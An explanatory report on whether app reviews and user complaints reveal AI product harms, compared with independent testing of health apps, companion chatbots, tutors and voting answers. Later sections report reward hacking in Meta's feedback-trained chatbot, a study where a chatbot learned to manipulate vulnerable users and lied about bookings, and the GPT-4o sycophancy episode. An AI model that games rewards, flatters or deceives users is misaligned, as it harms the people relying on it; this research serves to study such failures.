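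The complaints identified an issue that authorities later pursued. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The mother in Utah had written to the FTC about 19 months earlier. This doesn't establish that the FTC complaints led to the lawsuits, and the states' claims are still allegations.

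### Tests against an independent record

The studies of AI apps have no reliable record of harm to compare their results with. Food safety and medicine do have such records, and comparing complaint text with them has produced mixed results.

The most encouraging result came from New York City's health department. While investigating an outbreak of stomach illness, its staff noticed that diners had described their symptoms on Yelp without telling the city. The department then worked with Columbia University and Yelp, using software to screen about 294,000 restaurant reviews posted between July 2012 and March 2013. Cassandra Harrison and colleagues described the project in a 2014 report for the CDC. The software flagged 893 reviews, and an epidemiologist judged that 499 of them described a plausible case of food poisoning. Of the 468 that were recent or undated, only 3% matched an illness reported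 directly to the city.

The department selected 129 of the reviews for further investigation and managed to interview 27 of the reviewers. Through the interviews, it found three unreported outbreaks that had made 16 people ill, and inspectors found multiple food-handling violations at all three restaurants. By 2018, Thomas Effland and colleagues credited the system with helping to find 10 outbreaks. That is few for so many reviews, but officials had not known about any of them.

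The claim that reviews can predict which restaurants will fail an inspection has held up less well. In *Where Not to Eat?* (2013), Jun Seok Kang and colleagues matched Yelp reviews of Seattle restaurants with hygiene inspections. Their model distinguished severe offenders from restaurants with no violations 82% of the time, which suggested that cities could use reviews to decide where to send inspectors.

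Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho reanalysed the data in 2019 and found that the result depended on which inspections the model had to classify. Kang and colleagues had about 13,000 inspections but tested their model on only 612, all with extremely good or extremely bad scores. Most restaurants fall between those extremes, and inspectors have to choose among them too. When Altenburger and Ho used all the inspections to predict the actual score, adding Yelp reviews did not significantly improve predictions based on a restaurant's past inspections.

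In a later New York study by Farronato and Zervas, reviews did help to predict violations such as live cockroaches. Both findings may hold, because the studies tested different things. Farronato and Zervas predicted individual violations and compared reviews with the letter grade on the door, while Altenburger and Ho predicted a total score and used the full inspection history. Reviews may well help a diner who sees only a grade but add little for a health department with years of records. AI regulators are now closer to the diner's position, because most AI apps have no inspection history.

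The most discouraging test comes from medicine. WEB-RADR, a European project involving regulators, drug companies and universities, examined whether social media could reveal the side effects of medicines. In a 2018 study, Ola Caster and colleagues gathered more than six million Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs and checked whether standard statistical methods could pick out known safety signals. They measured the probability that a method would rank a true link between a drug and a side effect above a false one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Social media scored between 0.47 and 0.53. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of side-effect reports, scored between 0.55 and 0.69 on the same tests.

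Social media posts also gave early alerts less often than VigiBase. For the larger of the two sets of known signals, which contained 200, the posts gave an alert before the official date in at most 16% of cases, compared with 33% for VigiBase. Caster and colleagues advised against using social media for broad statistical monitoring at the expense of other work. The project's final recommendations still allowed for narrower uses, such as tracking drug abuse or the use of medicines during pregnancy.

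Part of that failure might not recur today, because the posts came from 2012 to 2015 and current language models are much better at distinguishing a side effect from a joke or a symptom of the original illness. But they can't recover information that the person never posted. A VigiBase report names a suspected drug and a reaction, and often comes from a doctor or pharmacist who has considered other explanations. The comparison favours formal complaints with well-designed questions over a general search of public posts.

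New York's success and WEB-RADR's failure also involved different tasks. The health department looked for one familiar harm that usually appears within days, and it could phone the reviewer and inspect the kitchen. WEB-RADR tried to detect many different side effects using only statistical analysis of posts. The Replika study's search was narrow, like New York's, but the researchers had no equivalent of the phone call or the inspection.

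### Discovering a harm and estimating its frequency

A credible complaint can establish that a kind of harm exists. *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined screenshots of Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. It identified six categories of harmful behaviour in 35,390 excerpts shared by 10,149 people. The categories included harassment and privacy violations, which were familiar, but also "relational transgression", which covers betrayals such as a chatbot claiming to cheat on its user, something few safety testers would have thought to check for.

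*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) adds confidence in the Replika reviews because it found the same harm by a different method, gathering detailed accounts from users of AI companions. The most pervasive harm that participants had actually experienced was sexual, violent or otherwise distressing content that they had neither started nor wanted. One participant deleted a companion on another app, Nomi, after two or three weeks because its behaviour had become so concerning. The complaints about Replika evidently did not come only from a few people with a grudge against its maker, Luka.

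None of this shows how common the harm is. To estimate that, an analyst would need to know how many people used the product and what share of those harmed wrote about it. The 800 harassment reviews are 1 in 193 of the reviews collected. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) cites 30.7 million downloads for Replika, which would mean one harassment review for about every 38,000 downloads. These ratios differ by a factor of about 200, and neither is the proportion of users whom Replika harassed.

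Even a study's own university can confuse a share of complaints with a share of users. Drexel University's summary of the research, *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, stated that 22% of users had experienced a persistent disregard for their boundaries. The figure was actually 22% of the 800 Replika reviews that the researchers had selected because they reported harassment.

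The opposite mistake is to treat a small number of complaints as reassurance. Even if secret misuse of data were widespread, few people would complain, because they wouldn't know about it. Shah and colleagues sorted permission complaints into groups and found that the smallest consisted of warnings about misuse of data and requests that Google remove an app. They took this as a sign that malicious behaviour is rare.

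Trends are somewhat safer to interpret than totals. If the same kinds of people keep writing reviews in the same way, a jump in one type of complaint suggests that something about the product has changed. This makes Replika's peak in December 2022 informative, although 2.97% still can't be read as a rate of harassment. An analyst would first have to rule out other causes of a jump, such as a change in the app's rating prompts or a wave of new users.

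### Users who test products on purpose

Some users also report how many times they tried a feature. A reviewer of an AI photo app, quoted by AlMulla and colleagues, complained that it had turned a dark-skinned friend white and said they had tried five times. The repetition makes the complaint more valuable because it suggests that the result wasn't a one-off accident.

Hong Shen and colleagues named this practice "everyday algorithm auditing" in a 2021 paper. They described how users notice a suspicious result, tell others, form theories and test them together, and sometimes bring about a correction. Professional testers can miss such faults because they don't share the users' background or don't use the product in the same situations. The paper's examples include Twitter's photo-cropping tool. In September 2020, users suspected that its previews favoured white faces over Black ones. They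 posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other to see which one Twitter displayed, then repeated the test with swapped positions and different backgrounds.

These experiments were much better evidence of cause than an ordinary complaint, since users changed one feature at a time. They still didn't show how often the tool favoured white faces, because people mostly shared the striking results. Twitter's researchers later ran the comparison on a large set of photographs and found a bias in the same direction. In 2021 they reported a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people and an 8% departure in favour of women.

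Later researchers have tried to make user audits more systematic. Alicia DeVos and colleagues asked people to look for harmful results in Google's image search, and reported in 2022 that participants relied heavily on their own experience of bias to decide what to search for. A varied group of users can therefore find more kinds of harm than a uniform one, but may still overlook harms that none of its members has experienced.

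Michelle Lam and colleagues built a tool in the same year that lets one person audit a system on a larger scale. The user rates a small number of online comments for toxicity, and the software predicts how that user would rate thousands more. It then shows where those predictions differ from the scores from Perspective, a Google service that websites use to moderate comments. In a trial, 17 people without technical training found problems that experts had already documented, as well as some that had received little attention, such as veiled hate speech that Perspective missed and reclaimed slurs that it wrongly penalised.

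## The view that many harms can be found only by independent testing

Users who experiment on a product, as people did with Twitter's photo-cropping tool, can judge only the results they see on their screens. Advocates of independent testing point out that many harms never appear there. Someone who gets a confident wrong answer, or whose data ends up with an advertiser, may be as satisfied as any other customer and give the product a high rating. To find such harms, somebody has to check the product's output against correct answers, inspect what the software does out of sight, or compare its users with similar people who didn't use it.

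Doctors have argued this about health apps for years. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Consumers Beware* (2018), the physician Timothy Plante warned that "a five-star rating doesn't replace clinical validation studies and FDA review". (The FDA is the US regulator of medicines and medical devices.)

### Five kinds of unobservable harm

An unobservable harm is one that users can't notice, or can't trace to the product, from personal experience. Most such harms involve credence qualities, and they fall roughly into five kinds.

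People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, which makes a wrong one hard for them to spot. A voter who asks for the registration deadline and gets last year's date may discover the mistake only at the polling station. Some users will catch such errors by checking elsewhere, so independent testing is not the only way to find them.

**Hidden data collection.** On Google Play's *Character AI* page in May 2026, the developer declared that Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, shares no data with third parties. In October, the app's App Store page listed location, contact details, identifiers and usage data among the information that the developer may use to track people across other companies' apps and websites. These labels may both be accurate, because the stores use different categories, but the developer supplies them and an ordinary user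 can't check either. A researcher can record the traffic that leaves a phone, but finding out what a company does with the data on its own servers takes an audit with inside access.

Some unfair treatment is visible only across many users. Suppose an AI tool that screens job applications accepts 50% of younger applicants and 40% of equally qualified older ones. A rejected 55-year-old knows only about their own case, which could have many innocent explanations. A tester who submitted equivalent applications would need nearly 400 from each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance.

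Some harms may become clear only long after a user has rated the product. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay may do well for a year and then find in an exam that they can't write one. Someone who spends most evenings with a companion app may lose touch with friends too gradually to notice on any one day.

**Losses visible only against a comparison group.** A pupil's maths may improve over a term with an AI tutor, but it might have improved more without one. If *Y*₁ is the pupil's grade with the tutor and *Y*₀ the grade the same pupil would have had without it, the loss is

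loss = *Y*₀ − *Y*₁

Nobody can observe the same pupil's grade both with and without the tutor. Researchers can estimate the average loss by giving the tutor to a randomly chosen half of a large group and comparing the two halves' grades. Even a million honest reviews from pupils who used the tutor would contain only guesses about *Y*₀, the grade each pupil would have received without it.

### Ratings and tested quality in health apps

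The closest direct tests of whether user ratings reflect hidden qualities come from health apps. The Organisation for the Review of Care and Health Apps (ORCHA), a British company, scores these apps on user experience, data privacy, and "professional and clinical assurance", which includes evidence that the app works. Britain's National Health Service accepts an overall score of 65 out of 100 as the threshold for recommending an app.

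*Don't judge a book or health app by its cover* (Hyzy, Bond and colleagues, 2024) compared ORCHA's scores for 881 Android apps with the apps' star ratings and download numbers. The study, led from Ulster University, found no statistically significant correlation between star ratings and any of the scores. Download numbers correlated only weakly with the scores, at 0.084 for user experience, 0.088 for privacy and −0.081 for clinical assurance. The negative figure means that apps with more downloads tended to have very slightly weaker clinical backing. Correlations of this size account for less than 1% of the variation between apps.

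*Grouping Digital Health Apps Based on Their Quality and User Ratings*, a 2025 follow-up from Ulster by Marek Zych, Bond and colleagues, covered 1,402 apps. It found a correlation of 0.002 between user ratings and ORCHA's overall score. The two studies used overlapping data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The follow-up also sorted the apps into four groups, each made up of apps with similar ratings and scores. The table gives each group's median overall score, and the other figures are for the group's most central app.

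| Group | Apps | User rating | Clinical assurance | Privacy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor user ratings | 220 | 3.23 | 57.0 | 61.3 | 63 |
| Weak clinical assurance and privacy | 252 | 4.58 | 35.1 | 42.4 | 46 |
| Weak clinical assurance | 415 | 4.47 | 31.9 | 67.5 | 54 |
| Good scores and good ratings | 515 | 4.60 | 73.0 | 66.4 | 74 |

The typical app with weak clinical assurance and privacy had a rating only 0.02 stars different from that of the typical app in the best group. Almost half of the apps had good ratings but weak clinical assurance. These apps got lower overall scores than the apps that users disliked, so an inspector who started with the lowest-rated apps would have checked better-scoring apps first.

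Results from other samples are mixed. Marek Zych and colleagues cite a study of 578 mental health apps in which privacy had no association with user ratings. *Attributes, Quality, and Downloads of Dementia-Related Mobile Apps for Patients With Dementia* found that apps with more than 5,000 downloads averaged 3.88 for quality, compared with 3.06 for less popular ones, but it included only 17 apps. The largest gaps were in how engaging and attractive the apps were, and the difference in the quality of their information was not statistically significant, so popularity seems to have followed the qualities that users could see.

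The ORCHA results have weaknesses too. Each app starts with 65 points, and two reviewers then add points for good practice and subtract them for risks, such as a missing privacy policy. The score mostly measures compliance and evidence, and an app can lack a clinical study without hurting anyone. User ratings also had almost no correlation (0.04) with ORCHA's score for user experience, which is odd because users presumably know whether they like using an app. One possible explanation is that ORCHA's score depends partly on whether the developer involved users in testing, which a customer wouldn't know. Another is that the ratings were too similar to correlate strongly with anything, since the middle half spanned only about 0.7 stars.

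ORCHA also helped to fund the 2024 study and employed some of its authors, and it has an interest in showing that ratings can't replace professional assessment. The research is good evidence that star ratings don't reveal whether a product has clinical backing, but weaker evidence that they don't reveal harm, because showing that would require measuring how often well-rated products cause harm.

### Instant Blood Pressure

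Instant Blood Pressure was a $4.99 iPhone app that claimed to measure blood pressure without a cuff. It was among the best-selling apps in Apple's store for much of its time there, and people downloaded it 140,000 times before it disappeared from sale in July 2015. When doctors at Johns Hopkins tested it, about four in five people with high blood pressure got a reading that wasn't high.

The doctors then analysed 261 user ratings and reviews. The latest version averaged four stars, and 59% of reviews gave it five. Reviewers praised accuracy in 42% of the reviews and mentioned inaccuracy in 10%. Six reviewers who claimed to be health professionals gave it an average of 4.2 stars.

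An app that misses most cases of high blood pressure could still seem accurate because most people don't have the condition. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 users have it and that the app detects 60 of them. If it gives a normal reading to all 700 of the others, it is correct for 760 people. An app that gave everyone a normal reading would be correct for 700. The 240 people it falsely reassures feel much the same as users with normal blood pressure, so they are unlikely to discover the error unless they also use a cuff.

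In a later study, *User experience of instant blood pressure*, participants at five clinics estimated their own blood pressure, measured it with the app and filled in a survey. Most thought the app was accurate, and this belief was about equally common whether or not the reading matched their estimate. People who got a higher reading than they expected enjoyed the app less, so the app may have received better reviews because it often missed high blood pressure.

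In December 2016 the company behind the app, Aura Labs, settled with the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC had alleged that the company falsely claimed the app was as accurate as a cuff, and that the company's owner gave the app five stars without disclosing his connection to it. Under the settlement, the company needs human clinical testing before making many kinds of claims about blood pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *Newport company settles FTC suit that alleged deception about blood pressure app* (2016) reported a court judgment of $595,945, but the FTC suspended it because the company and its executives couldn't pay.

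The Johns Hopkins team did not publish its test results until March 2016, eight months after the app had left the store. The results could still have helped warn people about similar apps, since Consumerist's *Pressing Your Phone Camera Against Your Finger* (2016) found plenty on sale. The FTC told Consumerist that it had limited resources and had made an example of the most popular app. In 2019, *Smartphone Apps to Support Self-Management of Hypertension* identified a few more apps that claimed to measure blood pressure with a phone alone, none of them approved as a validated medical device.

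About 26 of the reviews mentioned inaccuracy, which people who favour reading complaints could fairly call a warning, but about 110 praised the app's accuracy. Reading more reviews would not have settled who was right, whereas checking the app against a blood pressure cuff could do so in a few minutes.

### Whether users recognise AI features

Users of AI products may also not know that a feature uses AI. *The AI Invisibility Effect* (Kraishan, 2026) analysed about 1.48 million reviews of 422 popular free apps, collected between January 2024 and January 2025. Of these apps, 200 (47.4%) had AI features, which Kraishan identified from app descriptions, release notes and news reports. Only 11.9% of the reviews mentioned AI.

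Comparing those two percentages overstates the gap, because the 11.9% includes reviews of apps without AI. Among reviews of AI apps, the share was 23.7%, so about three in four still did not mention AI.

Kraishan concludes that users rarely recognise or describe AI features, but a review that doesn't mention AI is poor evidence that the reviewer didn't know about it. Someone may know that a photo editor uses AI and choose to write about its price. The study also searched for 74 specific terms, so it would have missed a complaint that "the suggestions have got worse". Kraishan recommends interviews to find out what users know.

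A customer whose bank app wrongly blocks a payment can report the problem without knowing that AI caused it. An analyst who searches only for reviews containing "AI" will miss that report, and the customer can't help the developer trace the fault.

Among the reviews that raised a concern about AI, 34.8% mentioned privacy, 3.1% ethics or bias, and 0.8% dependence on the app. The low figures for bias and dependence offer little reassurance, since both are hard for one person to see. Even the privacy figure reflects worry more than knowledge, since people can distrust an app without knowing what it does with their data.

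### Crisis tests of companion apps

Testing can reveal how a chatbot treats people who are unlikely to write a review. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) examined how chatbots respond to someone who is thinking about or planning suicide. Most of the team worked for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

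Liao and colleagues wrote profiles of six fictional users, ranging from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. A language model played each user in 20-turn conversations with the public versions of Character.AI, Replika and four general chatbots. On Character.AI, it talked to three characters: a friend, a therapist and a bully. Each character and each of the other chatbots had 120 conversations, for a total of 960. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then labelled every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as shaming the user, endorsing hopeless beliefs or taking the place of professional care. The researchers counted a conversation as "high-intensity" harm if it contained at least five instances of these behaviours.

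By that measure, 76.7% of conversations with Replika were harmful, as were 85.0% with Character.AI's friend character, 86.7% with its bully and 92.5% with its therapist. Grok 4.3, a general chatbot from xAI, reached 82.5%, so being a companion app does not fully explain the high rates. The rate was 35.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

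The store ratings of the two companion apps from around the same time look very different. Google Play showed 2.2 stars for Character.AI, from 2.28 million reviews. Unstar, a company that analyses app reviews, listed the same app at 4.3 stars on the US App Store, from 553,336 ratings. It listed Replika there at 4.4 or 4.5, depending on which of its figures is used. AppPricingLab's *Replika* page gave the app 4.3 stars on Google Play.

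| App | High-intensity harm in crisis tests (May–July 2026) | Google Play rating and date | US App Store rating and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 85.0–92.5%, depending on character | 2.2 (17 May 2026) | 4.3 (16 August 2026) |
| Replika | 76.7% | 4.3 (30 March 2026) | 4.4–4.5 (18 August 2026) |

A parent who looked up Replika in either store would have seen a high rating. Ratings in other countries varied only slightly more, from 4.1 stars in Denmark's App Store in June to 4.6 in the Philippines' App Store in April. Two apps are too few to show how ratings and crisis safety relate in general, but they show that a highly rated app can still get a very poor result.

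The reviews visible on Character.AI's Google Play page complained about advertising, so its 2.2-star rating may not have been a warning about safety. Unstar's *Is Character AI Safe & Legit?* (2026) reported that the rating had since fallen to about 1.9, and estimated that 30% of negative reviews concerned age verification, 25% ads and 20% subscription prices. The company had introduced age checks because of safety concerns about minors. One reviewer in Apple's store accepted that the checks might be for safety but still predicted that people would stop using the app. If Unstar's rough percentages are close to right, Character.AI's rating fell partly because the company tried to make the app safer.

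The transcripts help explain how a chatbot can please people and fail them in a crisis. When the simulated user was thinking about suicide but had no plan, the companion apps offered nonjudgmental listening about seven times per conversation. They directed the user to crisis help in only 5.4% of those conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. A lonely user will notice the listening but may not know a referral is missing. In one conversation, the simulated widow said she was about to end her life, and Replika warmly wished her good night.

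Results also depended heavily on the user. At the planning stage, companion apps averaged 29.2 harmful behaviours per conversation with the widow and 8.9 with a 26-year-old woman. The widow would have learned little from the younger woman's experience about what to expect.

These percentages depend on GPT-5.4's judgement. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours and mostly approved them, but their approval doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied the definitions correctly. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as one of the chatbots it assessed. Labelling mistakes could easily change the order of products with similar scores, but they are less likely to explain the gap between Replika's 76.7% and Claude Sonnet 5's 10.0%.

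### AI tutors and voting information

Two findings from autumn 2026 would have been very hard for users to make on their own. One comes from *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), in which Liu and colleagues reported a randomised trial involving 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

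A student in that course would have seen one final grade and had no way to know what it would have been without the tutor. Comparing grades with a friend in another section wouldn't have helped much, because the differences between students are far larger than the tutor's effect. Even if researchers could assign the tutor to individual students, they would need about 115 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. They would need more when whole classes share an instructor.

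The result doesn't mean that AI tutors in general are harmful. A trial in Sierra Leone, which Google DeepMind reported in June 2026, found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. The two studies differed in the product, the students and the way teachers used the tutor. A school choosing between tutors needs to know which result its own pupils are likely to get, and it can't learn that from their opinions of the software.

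The other finding is about voting information, which testers could check against the official rules. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) described a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

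A voter could have caught one of these mistakes by checking with an election office, but voters who check every answer have little need for a chatbot. One person's correction also isn't enough to estimate the error rate. To do that, someone has to ask many questions with known answers and count the failures, including those an ordinary user would have accepted.

Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web version. Outside tests often have this weakness, because developer interfaces make it easy to ask thousands of questions automatically but may not behave like the product the public uses. Liao and colleagues avoided this problem by using public interfaces.

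### What independent tests miss

Tests are small compared with everyday use, so they are poor at finding rare failures. Suppose a chatbot does something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The chance that a test of 960 conversations includes at least one such case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁹⁶⁰ ≈ 9%

If the public has a million conversations a day with the same chatbot, about 100 people a day will encounter the problem. Even if only one in 100 of them reports it, the developer will receive about one complaint a day. Ordinary users are much more likely than testers to encounter a failure like this, provided they can recognise it.

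Small samples also make chatbots harder to compare. Liao and colleagues had 120 conversations with each general chatbot, which is enough to distinguish Grok 4.3 from Claude Sonnet 5 but not to say with confidence that Claude Sonnet 5 is safer than GPT-5.5. If a chatbot had shown no high-intensity harm in 120 conversations, its true rate in the same situations could still be as high as about 1 in 40.

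The conversations were also staged. A language model imitating a suicidal teenager may write differently from a real teenager, and the profiles reflected life in Singapore, including its local forms of English. More importantly, the results describe what happens once a user is in crisis, so Replika's 76.7% is not the share of its users who come to harm. The test did not measure how many users reach such a crisis or how the chatbot's replies affect what they do next, and researchers would need to know both to estimate that share.

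Test results go out of date quickly. The crisis conversations took place between May and July 2026, and companion apps often change without public version numbers, so when the paper appeared in October, parents could not tell whether it still described the app on their child's phone. The 2025 health-app study was even more out of date when it was published, because it used assessments that ORCHA had published between January 2021 and January 2022. Star ratings also go out of date, but new ones arrive every day without anyone having to pay for another study.

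Finally, testers look for problems they have thought of. A laboratory comparison with a cuff could measure the error of the Instant Blood Pressure app, but the reviews revealed how people were using it. Although the app carried a disclaimer that it was for recreational use, eleven reviewers were managing treatment for high blood pressure with it, and another was monitoring their blood pressure after a heart transplant. Similarly, the nine harmful behaviours Liao and colleagues looked for don't include Replika's claims to have cheated on its users.

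## The view that user approval can rise with harm

Some researchers think people like certain chatbot answers for the same qualities that make those answers harmful, much as the Instant Blood Pressure app may have pleased users with falsely normal readings. They worry mainly about sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that is untruthful or against the users' interests. For example, someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly would usually rather hear that they didn't.

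Approval points the wrong way when users are more likely to approve of a harmful answer than of a harmless one:

P(approval | harm) > P(approval | no harm)

Approval is then worse than uninformative, because a thumbs-up raises the probability of harm and a thumbs-down lowers it.

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's rated conversations contain harmful flattery, and that users give a thumbs-up to 85% of those conversations and to 80% of the rest. Then only 1.5% of the thumbs-down conversations contain harmful flattery. A developer who read thumbs-down conversations to look for the problem would find less of it than by reading the same number of conversations at random.

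Such a small difference matters mainly because developers use the feedback to choose between versions of a model and to train new ones. Training repeatedly shifts a model towards whatever earns approval, so a slight preference for flattery can produce a much more flattering model. The argument doesn't apply to harms that users notice and dislike, such as lost work or unexpected charges.

### How a reaction becomes a training reward

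Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Reward models traditionally learned from paid annotators who followed written guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta also used the reactions of ordinary users.

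People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, and they do so for about 1 in 1,000 messages. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. They collected a million answers, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that an answer would receive one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

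The team then trained three versions of a Llama chatbot. Training rewarded each version for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), based on expert annotators' judgements. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Meta then randomly assigned real users to the three versions and counted the hearts they gave.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
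|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell in both versions of the chatbot that Meta trained on heart reactions. The 28% increase in hearts was from 1.00 to 1.28 per 1,000 prompts, so very few reactions changed how the chatbot spoke to everyone.

Users often gave hearts to friendly goodbyes, and the version with the highest weight began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through a shortcut that its developers didn't intend. The misplaced goodbyes were easy to spot and did little damage. More seriously, the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. Removing such examples from the data made little difference, so the team relied on the safety reward to compensate.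 The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones.

Some of the changes may have been improvements. In an example from Han and colleagues, the preferred reply to an unhappy user was more encouraging and offered sources of support. However, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be especially open to flattery.

### An early warning from simulated users

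Six months before Meta's paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how badly this kind of training could go wrong (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Language models played the users and gave the feedback. The chatbot started as a small Llama model that its developer had already trained to behave safely.

In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. In another, the chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that failed without the users seeing it. Within a few rounds of training, the therapist encouraged harmful behaviour and the booking assistant claimed to have made bookings that didn't exist.

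The researchers then let only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the rest suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training, so a developer who looked only at averages would have seen little sign of the problem.

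Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to change how it treated vulnerable users. The team also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant began to talk users out of travelling.

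Williams and colleagues decided what the simulated users would reward, so their experiments can't show how many real people would reward the same things. The experiments do show that training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation even if only a small minority of users responds to the manipulation. Later evidence from real products has been less extreme. Meta's chatbot said goodbye too often, and in April 2025 ChatGPT began to flatter its users.

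### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

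OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-release tests measured it.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their votes, preferences and usage with those of people who had the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed their approval against the testers' unease and decided to launch.

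The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained, and by Sunday, after two days of monitoring feedback and other signals, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

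Aggregate approval had supported a launch that OpenAI later regretted, and further feedback helped to reverse it within days. One likely reason is that users can describe what is wrong when they complain, and a positivity rate doesn't include that information. The full launch also reached many more people than the A/B test, and the flattery was obvious enough for them to recognise. Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly cite the quick reversal as evidence for their approach, but a subtler form of sycophancy might have kept its good ratings and stayed in the product.

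It remains unclear how much the thumbs reward contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Its account includes no comparison of the update with and without that reward.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also admitted it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

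### Experiments on flattering advice

OpenAI's experience showed that users can approve of a sycophantic model, but it did not show how sycophancy affects them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested those effects in experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026).

The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in all of these cases, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of them on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, counting only replies that took a clear position. The models included GPT-4o and members of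 the Llama 3 family, so current models may score differently.

The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit readers had blamed the person they were playing, then read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the other experiment, participants described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

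| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or neutral replies | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9–15% higher in quality. In the experiments with warm or neutral replies and with live chat, they were also 13% more willing to return to the same AI for similar questions. Some called a chatbot objective or fair when it had simply agreed with them. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

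Making the replies warmer or more machine-like did not change their effect on participants' judgement. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Labelling advice as AI-written is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

Part of the harm falls on third parties. The friend who never gets an apology doesn't rate the chatbot and probably doesn't know it was involved.

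The effect on willingness to repair was smallest in the live chat, the most realistic experiment, at about half a point on the seven-point scale. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the advice and did not follow participants to see whether their relationships suffered. They did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some participants may have owed no apology.

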